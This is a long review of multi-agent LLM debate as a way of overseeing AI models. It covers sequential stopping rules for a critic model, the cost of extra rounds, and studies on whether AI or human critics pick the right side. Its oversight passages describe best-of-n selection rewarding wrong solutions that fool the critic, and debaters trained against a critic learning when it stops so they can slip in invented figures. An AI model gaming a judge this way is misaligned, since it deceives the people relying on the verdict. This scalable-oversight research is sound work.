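| 0.60 | +0.89 |
| 0.75 | +2.86 |
| 0.78 | +3.34 |
| 0.85 | +4.71 |

A first score of 0.85 brings the total past the upper boundary of 2.94, so the debate stops after one round. If the first score is 0.60, the debate continues. A second score of 0.75 then raises the total to 3.76, so the debate stops in round two. A first score of 0.20 also ends the debate after one round, with the finding that the debaters haven't converged.

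Two figures in the paper don't match its formula. The paper gives 3.50 for a score of 0.78, and it gives the score that favours neither hypothesis as about 0.55, when the formula gives about 0.52. Neither error changes a decision in the example.

The test also fits debates awkwardly in two ways. First, it assumes that one hypothesis is true throughout, but debaters can disagree at first and then converge. If the scores are 0.30 and then 0.85, the total is only 2.19 and the debate continues, although 0.85 in the first round would have ended it. Second, Morandi defines *H*₀ as the case in which another round is justified, yet accepting *H*₀ at the lower boundary ends the debate. That makes sense if a person or a stronger model then takes over, as Morandi suggests. A designer who wants the debaters to keep arguing should remove the lower boundary.

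### What happened with real debates

In simulations with these curves, the test stopped after 2.38 rounds on average and identified the correct hypothesis 98.3% of the time. Stopping at the first score of 0.85 or more took 6.79 rounds and was right 79.5% of the time. But the simulated scores came from the same curves that the test assumed, and Morandi had chosen those curves to produce a planned number of rounds.

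The experiment with real models was much harder. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated 200 questions from each of GSM8K and MMLU, the school maths problems and exam questions used in earlier experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the critic. Morandi fitted the curves for each benchmark on 40 other questions and redefined them so that *f*₀ described debates that ended in a wrong answer and *f*₁ described those that ended in a right one. Each debate could last at most eight rounds.

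| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One answer each, majority vote | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.06 |
| MMLU | One answer each, majority vote | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the test used about a quarter as many calls as five rounds of debate. A plain vote used even fewer and was just as accurate as the five rounds, so the test saved calls by skipping debate that had no measurable benefit. The test stopped after one round on 98% of the questions, so it was nearly the same as the vote with a call to the critic added. It scored two points lower, a difference of four questions, and Morandi notes that a gap this small could easily be chance.

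On MMLU, the test ran to the cap on 99.5% of questions because agreement scores were similar whether the answer was right or wrong. In the debates used for fitting, the average score was 0.93 when the final answer was correct and 0.95 when it wasn't. With the fitted curves, even a perfect score of 1 adds only about 0.07 to the total, so eight perfect scores would bring it to roughly 0.6. Agreement can be a poor guide because models sometimes converge on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, the models initially disagreed on 1,963 exam questions, and by the final round they were unanimous on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%).

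Morandi treats the MMLU result as a success for the fitting step, since a designer can see from overlapping curves that the critic's score is useless before the system goes into service. That is a sensible use of the method, but it requires enough wrong answers to fit a curve, and 40 questions can't have supplied many. The paper doesn't give the number. At the accuracies in the table, 40 MMLU questions would produce two or three wrong answers on average, and 40 GSM8K questions would produce 0.4 if the error rate was 1%. Morandi did fit a curve for wrong GSM8K answers, so there was presumably at least one. If so, the chance that there was only one is about 80% at that error rate. Each debate can supply several scores, but scores from one debate are poor evidence about how other debates behave.

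The fitted GSM8K curves also have a strange shape. The one for right answers, Beta(0.55, 0.10), rises towards both ends of the scale, so nearly complete disagreement counts as strong evidence of a right answer. A score of 0.05 adds about 13.5, enough to stop the debate and declare consensus. A score of 1.00 adds 266.7, which would imply that this score is about 10¹¹⁶ times as likely in a debate that ends correctly as in one that ends wrongly, a ratio that no set of 40 questions could support. Both figures depend on how close to 1 the program allows a score to be before it takes the logarithm.

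### The gap between side scores as the input

Debaters with assigned sides rarely agree, so the critic needs an input other than agreement. The natural choice is the gap between the two sides' scores. The hypotheses then become "the side for the claim is right" and "the side against is right", and crossing either boundary gives a verdict. A total between the boundaries means the evidence is too weak to choose, which is a better reason for another round than disagreement.

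Suppose the clinic debate's critic scores each side out of 10, and researchers have run it on many claims with known answers. They find that the gap, for minus against, averages +1 when the claim is true and −1 when it is false. In both cases the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The log-likelihood ratio is then

2 × 1 × gap / 2² = gap / 2,

so each point of lead adds half a point to the total. If the side for the tool scores 6.4 and the side against scores 7.0, the gap of −0.6 adds −0.3. At that rate, it would take ten rounds to reach −2.94. A gap of six points would settle the debate in one. With a less erratic critic, smaller gaps would count for more. If the standard deviation were 1, the same gap of −0.6 would add −1.2 and three such rounds would be enough.

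Fitting is easier with assigned sides because researchers can choose equal numbers of true and false claims instead of waiting for strong models to make mistakes. The fitted averages also account for a critic that consistently favours one side. If the gap averages +1.5 for true claims and −0.5 for false ones, a lead of half a point for the claim is neutral.

The error rate *α* is the chance that the test upholds a false claim, which differs from the share of upheld claims that are false. If one claim in five is true and both error rates are 5%, the test upholds 19 true claims and 4 false ones of every 100 claims tested, so about 17% of the claims it upholds are false.

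Harrasse and colleagues also give a probability model for the gap in D3. They treat each round as a trial that succeeds if the gap is wider than in the round before, then use the number of successes to estimate the gap. The model can't supply a threshold because it estimates how often the gap widens, not how large it is or which side is right. If the prior is uniform, a gap that grows by a tenth of a point in each of four rounds gets an estimate of 5/6, while a very large gap that shrinks slightly in each round gets 1/6.

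### Why rereading the transcript breaks the test

Wald's test adds the scores' log-likelihood ratios because it assumes the scores are independent under either hypothesis. A critic that reads the whole transcript after every round violates this assumption. Its third score depends on the arguments from rounds one and two, which already determined its first two scores, so the test counts those arguments again.

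With Morandi's example curves, a critic score of 0.65 after the first round adds 1.50 to the total. If the second round contains nothing new and the critic gives 0.65 again, the total reaches 2.99 and the debate stops, although the evidence hasn't changed. If the critic always repeated its first score, about 12% of debates that hadn't converged would stop within eight rounds as if they had.

Morandi tested milder dependence by simulating scores that were each partly correlated with the previous round's score. The target for both error rates was 5%.

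| Correlation | Wrongly finds convergence | Wrongly finds no convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.41 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 7.2% |

With independent scores, the errors are well below 5% because the total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. A moderate correlation between scores therefore raises the errors without pushing them above 5%. Morandi emphasises that errors at a correlation of 0.6 are still within 1.5 times the target, but they are also more than four times as high as with independent scores. Morandi considers a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 plausible for real debates but did not measure it. The correlation could easily be higher for a critic that rereads everything or, like D3's, sees its earlier scores.

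Asking the critic to score only the new turns would remove the most obvious double counting. The scores still wouldn't be independent, because any misunderstanding the critic has of the question would affect its scores in every round.

### Thresholds that allow for related scores

A sounder approach is to estimate how likely each new score is given the earlier ones. If a critic that has just given 0.65 nearly always gives it again, the second 0.65 should add almost no evidence. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents that work in several steps while another model scores their progress. A simple classifier is trained for each step to estimate, from all the scores so far, how likely the run is to fail.

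To limit false alarms, they then set the threshold from whole runs that succeeded. They record the highest value the evidence of failure reached in each run and place the threshold near the top of these peaks. A successful run triggers a false alarm only if its peak passes the threshold, so this method accounts for every check at once, however the scores within a run are related. It does require new runs to resemble the ones used for fitting.

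The same method would work for a debate. To limit wrong verdicts in favor of a claim, researchers would run debates on claims they knew to be false and record the largest lead that the side arguing for the claim reached in each one. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of such debates will pass the threshold, they need at least log 0.05 / log 0.95 debates, which rounds up to 59. With exactly 59, the threshold is the largest of these recorded leads. They would need another 59 debates on true claims to limit wrong verdicts against a claim. If researchers had to wait for wrong answers to arise on their own, they would need far more questions, about 5,900 to collect 59 mistakes at a 1% error rate.

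The test also caught more failures when it used the history of scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40%. Their method caught 78% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 31% of successful ones. A peak threshold on the latest score alone also stayed within the limit, but caught only 36% of failing runs. Most designers would accept only a much lower false alarm limit for ending a debate.

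*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from the share of questions on which the user will tolerate a wrong automatic answer. After each round, the system records the leading answer's probability and its margin over the runner-up. It then finds the most similar debates in the fitting set at the same round, calculates how often their leading answers were right, and subtracts allowances for the small sample and for differences between the debates. If the result is high enough, the system returns the answer. If the result is still too low after the last round, a person decides. The allowances cover every round, however the scores within a debate depend on one another.

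Setting a threshold this way takes a lot of data. With the researchers' settings, the allowance for sample size is about 15 percentage points for 128 similar debates and 7.6 for 512, the most the system uses. Even if all 512 ended correctly, the guaranteed reliability would be at most 92.4%. The researchers also reserve five points for other errors, so the system can never act on an error tolerance below about 12.6%.

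On the four larger benchmarks, the method answered 28% to 84% of the questions and got 89% to 97% of those right. However, the tolerances were generous. They allowed errors on 22% to 38% of all questions, while the debates' final answers were wrong on only 5% to 24%. Always returning the final answer would have met every tolerance. A plain confidence threshold, tuned to answer the same share of questions, was about as accurate. The advantage of the more complicated method is that it sets the threshold from a stated tolerance, without a separate search for each task.

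A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all valid together, so researchers can check the results as often as they like, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes a related idea, the e-value, as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis, whenever the gambler stops. But the game has to be fair given everything that has already happened, so the guarantee can fail if the critic repeats itself and the model of its scores ignores the repetition.

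For a single debate, these intervals are also too wide. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for estimating how often a model's answers are unacceptable from *n* independent samples. The interval extends either side of the observed rate by

√( log(2 log₂(2*n*) / *δ*) / (2*n*) ),

where *δ* is the permitted chance of error. As printed, the formula isn't quite wide enough to hold for an unlimited number of samples, but it gives a fair idea of the scale. With *δ* at 5%, five samples give a margin of ±0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and eight give ±0.56. A margin of ±0.10 takes about 300. No debate runs for 300 rounds, so confidence sequences are better suited to tracking a critic's error rate over many separate debates.

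## What is lost by stopping early?

A good threshold limits how often a debate ends early with the wrong verdict, but stopping early only loses accuracy if more debate would have corrected that verdict. Further rounds can also overturn correct verdicts, so the net gain from continuing is the number of wrong verdicts corrected minus the number of correct verdicts overturned.

Suppose a critic is right in 80 of 100 debates after two rounds. If the debates continue to round five, the critic corrects 30% of its wrong verdicts and overturns 5% of its right ones. That makes six corrections and four reversals, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. Stopping every debate at round two would produce six false stops, but the net loss would be only two verdicts. If the critic had started at 90%, the same rates would give 3 corrections and 4.5 reversals per 100 debates, and the extra rounds would do harm.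 With a share *a* of verdicts right at the stopping point, a correction rate *c* and a reversal rate *r*, the gain is

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *r*,

which in this example reaches zero when *a* is about 86%. A change rate alone, such as the 6% that Harrasse and colleagues found when they ran D3's debates past the stopping point, can't show whether the extra rounds helped.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many answers real debates corrected and how many they made wrong. Four slightly altered copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 300 exam questions and then debated them for five rounds, with no assigned sides. A majority vote before the debate was right on 217 questions. The debate corrected 18 of the other 83 answers and made 6 of the 217 wrong, so the final score was 229. On 16 of the 18 corrected questions, at least one debater had given the right answer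 before the debate, so the debate mostly recovered right answers that had been outvoted.

They also scored every round, averaging over four such teams and five benchmarks. Accuracy was 76.5% before any debate, 78.0% after one round, 78.3% after two and 78.5% after three, then 78.1% and 78.2% after the last two. Stopping after two or three rounds would not have lowered average accuracy. Meanwhile, the share of questions on which at least one debater held the right answer fell from 84.0% to 79.3%, because debaters with a right minority answer gave it up, leaving later rounds little chance to recover it.

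Many rounds leave the debaters' answers unchanged. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions about political and social issues. In every configuration, a model's first and last answers matched in more than 90% of comparisons, even though hostile instructions made the models report far more disagreement. These questions have no right answer, and a debater that keeps its position may still change a critic's judgment, but a lot of disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that another round will matter.

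### What another round costs

Each round adds text that the models must reread in later rounds. Suppose two debaters together write 600 tokens a round, and each rereads all the earlier rounds before writing. In round five, each debater reads 2,400 tokens. The table counts the tokens that all the models read.

| Schedule | Debaters | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rounds, critic reads once at the end | 12,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
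| Five rounds, critic reads after every round | 12,000 | 9,000 | 21,000 |
| Stop after two rounds, critic reads after each | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

Checking after every round adds 6,000 tokens to a debate that runs to the end, and a stop at round two saves 18,000 of the 21,000. If every debate either stops at round two or runs to five, more than a third must stop early for checking to use fewer tokens than running all five rounds and having the critic read the transcript once.

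That figure ignores the cost of writing. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the break-even share falls to about 22%, because an early stop also saves three rounds of writing. Checking less often lowers the share more. A critic that reads only after round two and, if the debate continues, again at the end adds 1,200 tokens to a full debate. If only reading is counted, that schedule breaks even when about 9% of debates stop early.

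In the earlier example, going from two rounds to five produced two more right verdicts per 100 debates. If the critic reads once in either case, the extra rounds add 12,600 tokens of reading per debate, or 630,000 for each additional right verdict. That much extra reading may be worthwhile for a medical question but not for a trivia quiz.

### How much one objection can do

The best evidence for very short debates comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which studies whether a debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. One debater writes a solution and argues for it. The opposing debater reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree. The critic decides whether the solution is correct. (The paper calls the opposing debater the critic, and the critic the judge.) Each debater writes two speeches without seeing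 the other's speech from the same round.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the debater who wrote the solution argues for it unopposed. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A program could check every solution, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for spotting correct solutions and for spotting incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a critic that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%. The difference matters because an unopposed debater makes critics more likely to approve.

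The table shows the five pairings of debaters and critic. The last two columns show how often the critic did its own working when it reached a correct verdict, first in consultancy and then in debate.

| Task | Debaters | Critic | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
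| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairings and made no measurable difference to the other two. The gain depends partly on the prompt, since a simpler one halved the first figure to 7.3 points. Most of the improvement came from critics approving fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the rate of wrong approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while critics rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on code, because giving the critic a second independent consultant didn't close the gap.

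Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions are met. The opposing debater has to be better than the unaided critic at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the critic has to check what the opposing debater writes instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained from debate and neither held in the two that didn't, so these results can't show which condition matters more.

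The evidence for checking is also weaker than the table suggests. In the successful pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was within three points of the opposing debater's. A critic that copied the opposing debater's stance would also match its score, and copying would fit the earlier suspicion that critics accept whatever objections they read. So even when a critic works through the problem in writing, that work may not determine its verdict.

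The most important test for early stopping removed the rebuttals. Critics in the successful pairings did as well with only the solution and the opposing debater's first speech as with the full debate, and 94% to 99% of their verdicts were the same. The unsuccessful pairings gained nothing in either format. Kenton and colleagues, whom Qian cites, had earlier also found no significant benefit from additional turns.

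The full debates had only two rounds of speeches, so the experiment can't show what a fourth or fifth round would add. The opposing debater was also free to agree. Its mistakes were mostly approving wrong solutions, and it rarely invented faults. A debater with an assigned side has to object even when the claim is true, so one objection may be too little, even if it is enough when the debater is trying to be right. In the clinic debate, a debater assigned to object would raise the text reminders whether or not they had any effect, and the critic would need the reply that few patients had signed up for them.

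### When the solution is chosen to please the critic

Longer debates did better in a different kind of test. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-*n* selection instead of training to explore what would happen if debaters were trained to win. This method draws *n* solutions at random from a pool and keeps the one the critic scores highest. A larger *n* puts more pressure on the critic, because the draw is more likely to include a wrong solution that looks convincing.

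For each question, one debater wrote 50 solutions. The opposing debater wrote 50 objections to each solution, and in the longest version the first debater wrote 20 rebuttals to each objection. In all, this took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. The critic gave each exchange a probability that the solution's author should win. With draws from a pool of *N*, the chance of keeping the solution ranked *r* from the bottom is

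(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The researchers then measured how often the chosen solution was correct.

On programming problems with no opposing debater, the chosen solutions won more often but were correct less often as selection increased. Adding an objection reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on an older, easier set of ARC puzzles. On mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, an objection helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. Selecting the most damaging objections or the best rebuttals made no clear difference.

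When the researchers gave the solution's author as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used, debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, so its advantage there did not come only from more text. On the proofs, the extra thinking did better. The main experiment used only 28 questions, although another 30 chosen at random showed much the same pattern.

These results may be compatible with those of Elasky and colleagues because one experiment counts how many verdicts a rebuttal changes, while the other measures the quality of the selected solution. Suppose a critic wrongly gives its two highest scores to two bad solutions out of 50, and a rebuttal would expose both. Correcting them changes only 4% of the verdicts, but with *n* at 10, selection picks one of them about 34% of the time. A rebuttal round that changes few verdicts can therefore matter a great deal when selection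 favors solutions the critic overrates.

The models also worked under different conditions. Arcadia Alignment's critic gave its verdict in a single token, without writing out any reasoning, so it may have relied more on the debaters' reasoning. The debaters couldn't reason privately before responding. The opposing debater often listed several faults and withdrew them before it found a real one, which would make a critic more likely to discount the real one too. A rebuttal could clear up that confusion, which might not arise if the opposing debater could think first. Running best-of-*n* selection with critics and debaters that can reason would show how much each difference matters.

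For now, the number of rounds should depend on what the verdict is for. A single objection is a reasonable default for answering a question once. If the critic's scores will be used to select or train other models, cutting the rebuttal is riskier.

### Debate against a vote or one longer answer

Even when more rounds help, the same computation might be more useful elsewhere. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a small model with a majority vote on the answers the copies gave before debating. The debates had no critic or assigned sides, and ended in a vote. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

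| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each debater assigns a weight to every possible answer. The probability that a debater gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the debater's total weight. After each round, the debater increases each answer's weight by the number of debaters, including itself, that gave that answer.

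For example, a debater with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one is right 60% of the time. If all five debaters are like this, it expects to read three right answers and two wrong ones, which would bring its weights to 6 and 4, still 60%. In a particular debate it might read four right answers and rise to 70%, or two and fall to 50%, but the average doesn't move. In symbols, with total weight *A*, *N* answers to read and a chance *p* of being right, the expected new chance is

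(*Ap* + *Np*) / (*A* + *N*) = *p*.

A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale. The result holds only if the debaters a model reads are, on average, as likely to be right as the model itself.

Debate can make a majority vote less accurate, even if each debater's average accuracy stays the same, because it can remove the independence that makes the vote useful. If five independent debaters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If they influence one another until they always agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

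Choi and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost when debaters abandon right answers. They used a rule that stopped a debater from changing its answer once it was right. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above the vote. The rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answers. Protecting the majority answer instead also improved the debates, but the best average was 76.3%, slightly below the vote.

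The theorem assumes that debaters count answers and ignore the reasons for them, which a critic should avoid doing. Zhao and colleagues tested whether reasons matter by deleting every mention of the answer from right and wrong explanations of the same length. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, debaters favoured the right answer more after reading a right explanation than after reading a wrong one. Arguments can therefore carry information that a vote count leaves out.

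Their comparison with voting was more favourable to debate. With computing budgets that they treat as equal, debate averaged 74.8% with Qwen3-4B, against 71.6% for a vote over 20 independent answers. With another small model, OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. Most of the Qwen lead comes from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points.

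The alternative to a vote is to let one model think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one model with several multi-agent systems under the same limit on thinking tokens. In the debates, two models answered and criticised each other's answers, then another model chose the final answer. The questions required linking several facts. The averages below cover four models and two benchmarks.

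| Limit on thinking tokens | One model | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate's lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence in its favour, because neither system could reason usefully with so few. At larger budgets, a single model was slightly ahead on average, although debate sometimes did better with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The token limit excludes prompts, so it doesn't count the tokens debaters use to re-read each other's text. Counting them would favour the single model further.

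Tran and Kiela argue from information theory that messages between models can't contain more information about the answer than the full context they came from, so an ideal reader of the full context would do at least as well as one that sees only the messages. But real models can overlook things in a long context, and then another model's message might help. When they masked or replaced 70% of the context, a system that passed work along a chain of models overtook the single model. They did not run that test with debate.

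How the debaters behave also affects the comparison. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, pairs of models looked for mistakes in other models' answers. In four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better debater working alone, on a measure that weights finding errors more heavily than avoiding false alarms. A version that told the debaters to supply missing evidence and accept good points beat single-model voting with the same token budget. Before adding rounds to a competitive debate, it would make sense to compare it with single-model voting and with a debate that uses better instructions, since both need less compute than extra rounds.

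### When people decide to stop

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, every extra round lowered the human judges' score, so they had a reason to weigh what they would lose by stopping. They were right in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of consultancies. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and consultancies 4.0. Each round of debate gave the judge an average of 0.09 bits of information about the right answer, more than the 0.05 deducted for it. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the average gain per round was about zero, so the judges would have scored better by giving each answer 50% and stopping immediately.

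Some judges still stopped too soon. Of the wrong verdicts in human debates, 25% came after a single round and another 8% came immediately after the judge had switched sides, before either debater could respond. Together these make up about eight debates. If another round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%, but nobody continued those debates. The 25% would also be easier to interpret alongside the share of right verdicts that came after one round. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring a second round, and one more round whenever the judge's preferred side changes. This adds little debating and would suit an AI critic too.

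They also suggest keeping another round possible, even if it rarely happens, because a debater who may have to face a reply has less to gain from a false claim. They suggest this may help explain why their debates worked better than earlier ones with only one or two turns, although the earlier debates also differed in letting judges skim the story.

A stopping rule that the debaters can predict weakens that pressure. If the side for the scheduling tool knows the critic always stops after that side's second turn, it can save an invented figure about the reminders for that turn. Continuing debates past the stopping point wouldn't reveal this loss if the debaters had written their earlier turns expecting a reply. Debaters that don't know the rule may not exploit it, but debaters trained against the critic could learn when it tends to stop.

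## How often does an AI critic pick the right side?

Researchers measure a critic's accuracy by running debates on questions whose answers they know and counting how often the critic picks the right side without being told which it is. With two candidate answers, a critic that guesses will be right half the time.

That count also reflects what the critic already knew. An accuracy of 85% is an improvement for a critic that would have scored 60% unaided, but a decline for one that would have scored 90%. Some researchers measure the unaided score in a separate run without arguments. Others ask each critic for a verdict before and after the debate, which also shows how many answers the debate corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong.

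Experimenters test whether having an opponent matters by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues one side unopposed. They usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a critic that believes whatever it reads scores 50%. A capable consultant that could choose its side would probably pick the right one more than half the time, so the usual comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancy.

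In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) compared debates about contract questions with and without an AI critic. Adding the critic raised accuracy in all three set-ups in which one model played every role.

### Debates about a text the critic can't read

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two debaters argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Only the debaters could read the story. AI critics picked the right answer 76% of the time and people 88%. Without the arguments, AI critics scored 48% and people 60%.

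People's confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were right. Khan and colleagues found that 94% of the verdicts people gave with at least 75% confidence were right, and these verdicts covered 65% of the questions. Letting people question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy.

When the story is hidden, the critic always has something to learn, and one passage may settle the question. In many practical uses, the critic has the same documents as the debaters and needs help reasoning about them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as critics. Without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat asking the critic directly, and it could lower accuracy when the critic was much weaker than the debaters or was the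 same model. The later coding and puzzle experiments by Elasky and colleagues were also mixed, with large gains for some pairings and none for others.

### One hundred claims and no hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested people and AI critics on the same debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers made a second version of each debate with the order of the arguments reversed, giving 200 transcripts. Across all their experiments, they analysed verdicts from 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models.

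The design largely determined people's starting accuracy. Every topic came with a general belief, true or false, that made the matching specific statement more plausible. For example, the false general belief about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has built a reliable one. A person who believes this will tend to reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and accept the false one that the government merely funded research and then lost interest.

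The researchers asked people about the general belief first and aimed for equal numbers on each side. When the groups were uneven, they randomly removed responses from the larger one. In the main debate experiment, people with the true general belief started at 61.7% on the specific statements, and people with the false belief started at 20.0%. The combined starting figure of 41.3% depends on the mix of beliefs in the sample, so it isn't an estimate of how much the public knows about these subjects.

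Without further instructions, the five commercial models had starting accuracies between 84% and 93%. To create critics with more errors to correct, the researchers also ran versions in which the prompt assigned the model a true or false general belief, which lowered average starting accuracy to about 50%.

### What people learned

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a statistically significant gain. Of the 92 people in the sample, 19 went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Since 54 of the 92 were wrong at the start, only 13 or 14 would have gone from wrong to right if 23 people had switched at random. The debates therefore seem to have moved people towards the right answer, rather than just making them change their answers.

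The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive. With 92 people, the difference from 50% could easily be chance. People who began with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, so most of them were still wrong after three rounds.

Consultancy didn't help. Accuracy among the 80 people in that group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet their average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, a larger increase than in the debates. Someone who reads only one side's case may feel well informed without seeing it challenged.

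People who were confident after a debate were more often right, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In a larger sample that also included people who later discussed the debate in groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% among people whose confidence was at least 75, and 75.0% among those whose confidence was at least 85, who made up 27.6% of the sample. People with low confidence before the debate gained about four points more than the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

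Carro and colleagues also asked another group about a different statement on the same subject after the debate, to see whether what they had learned carried over. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. This is similar to the result for the debated statement, but with only 89 people, 58.4% isn't clearly better than guessing.

### What AI critics learned

The table shows people alongside the five commercial models with no assigned belief. The counts follow from the published percentages.

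| Critic | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

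Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was larger, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.068).

The debates raised people's accuracy much more than any model's. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each corrected 43% of their wrong answers, compared with 35% for people, and changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones (last two columns). The two models' accuracy rose less because they had few wrong answers to correct, and a critic that starts at 93% can gain at most seven points.

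Starting with high accuracy also means having more right answers to lose. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of its 16 wrong answers, the best rate in the table, but its accuracy fell slightly because it changed 11 of its 180 right answers to wrong ones. People changed about 11% of their right answers to wrong ones. If they had started at 85% and changed their minds at the same rates, their accuracy would also have fallen, by nearly four points.

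The title of Carro and colleagues' paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too sweeping, because two of the five commercial models corrected themselves well. Claude Sonnet 4, however, lost more right answers than it gained. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so having an opposing debater made little difference to it.

The counts for the models are less reliable than they look. Each model read two versions of the debate on each claim, so its 190 to 198 verdicts cover only 100 claims. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and didn't have experts check them. Even a few faulty claims would matter for a critic that ends with eight wrong verdicts.

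Three small open models did worse. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. Most of their losses came from debates where the wrong side's argument appeared first.

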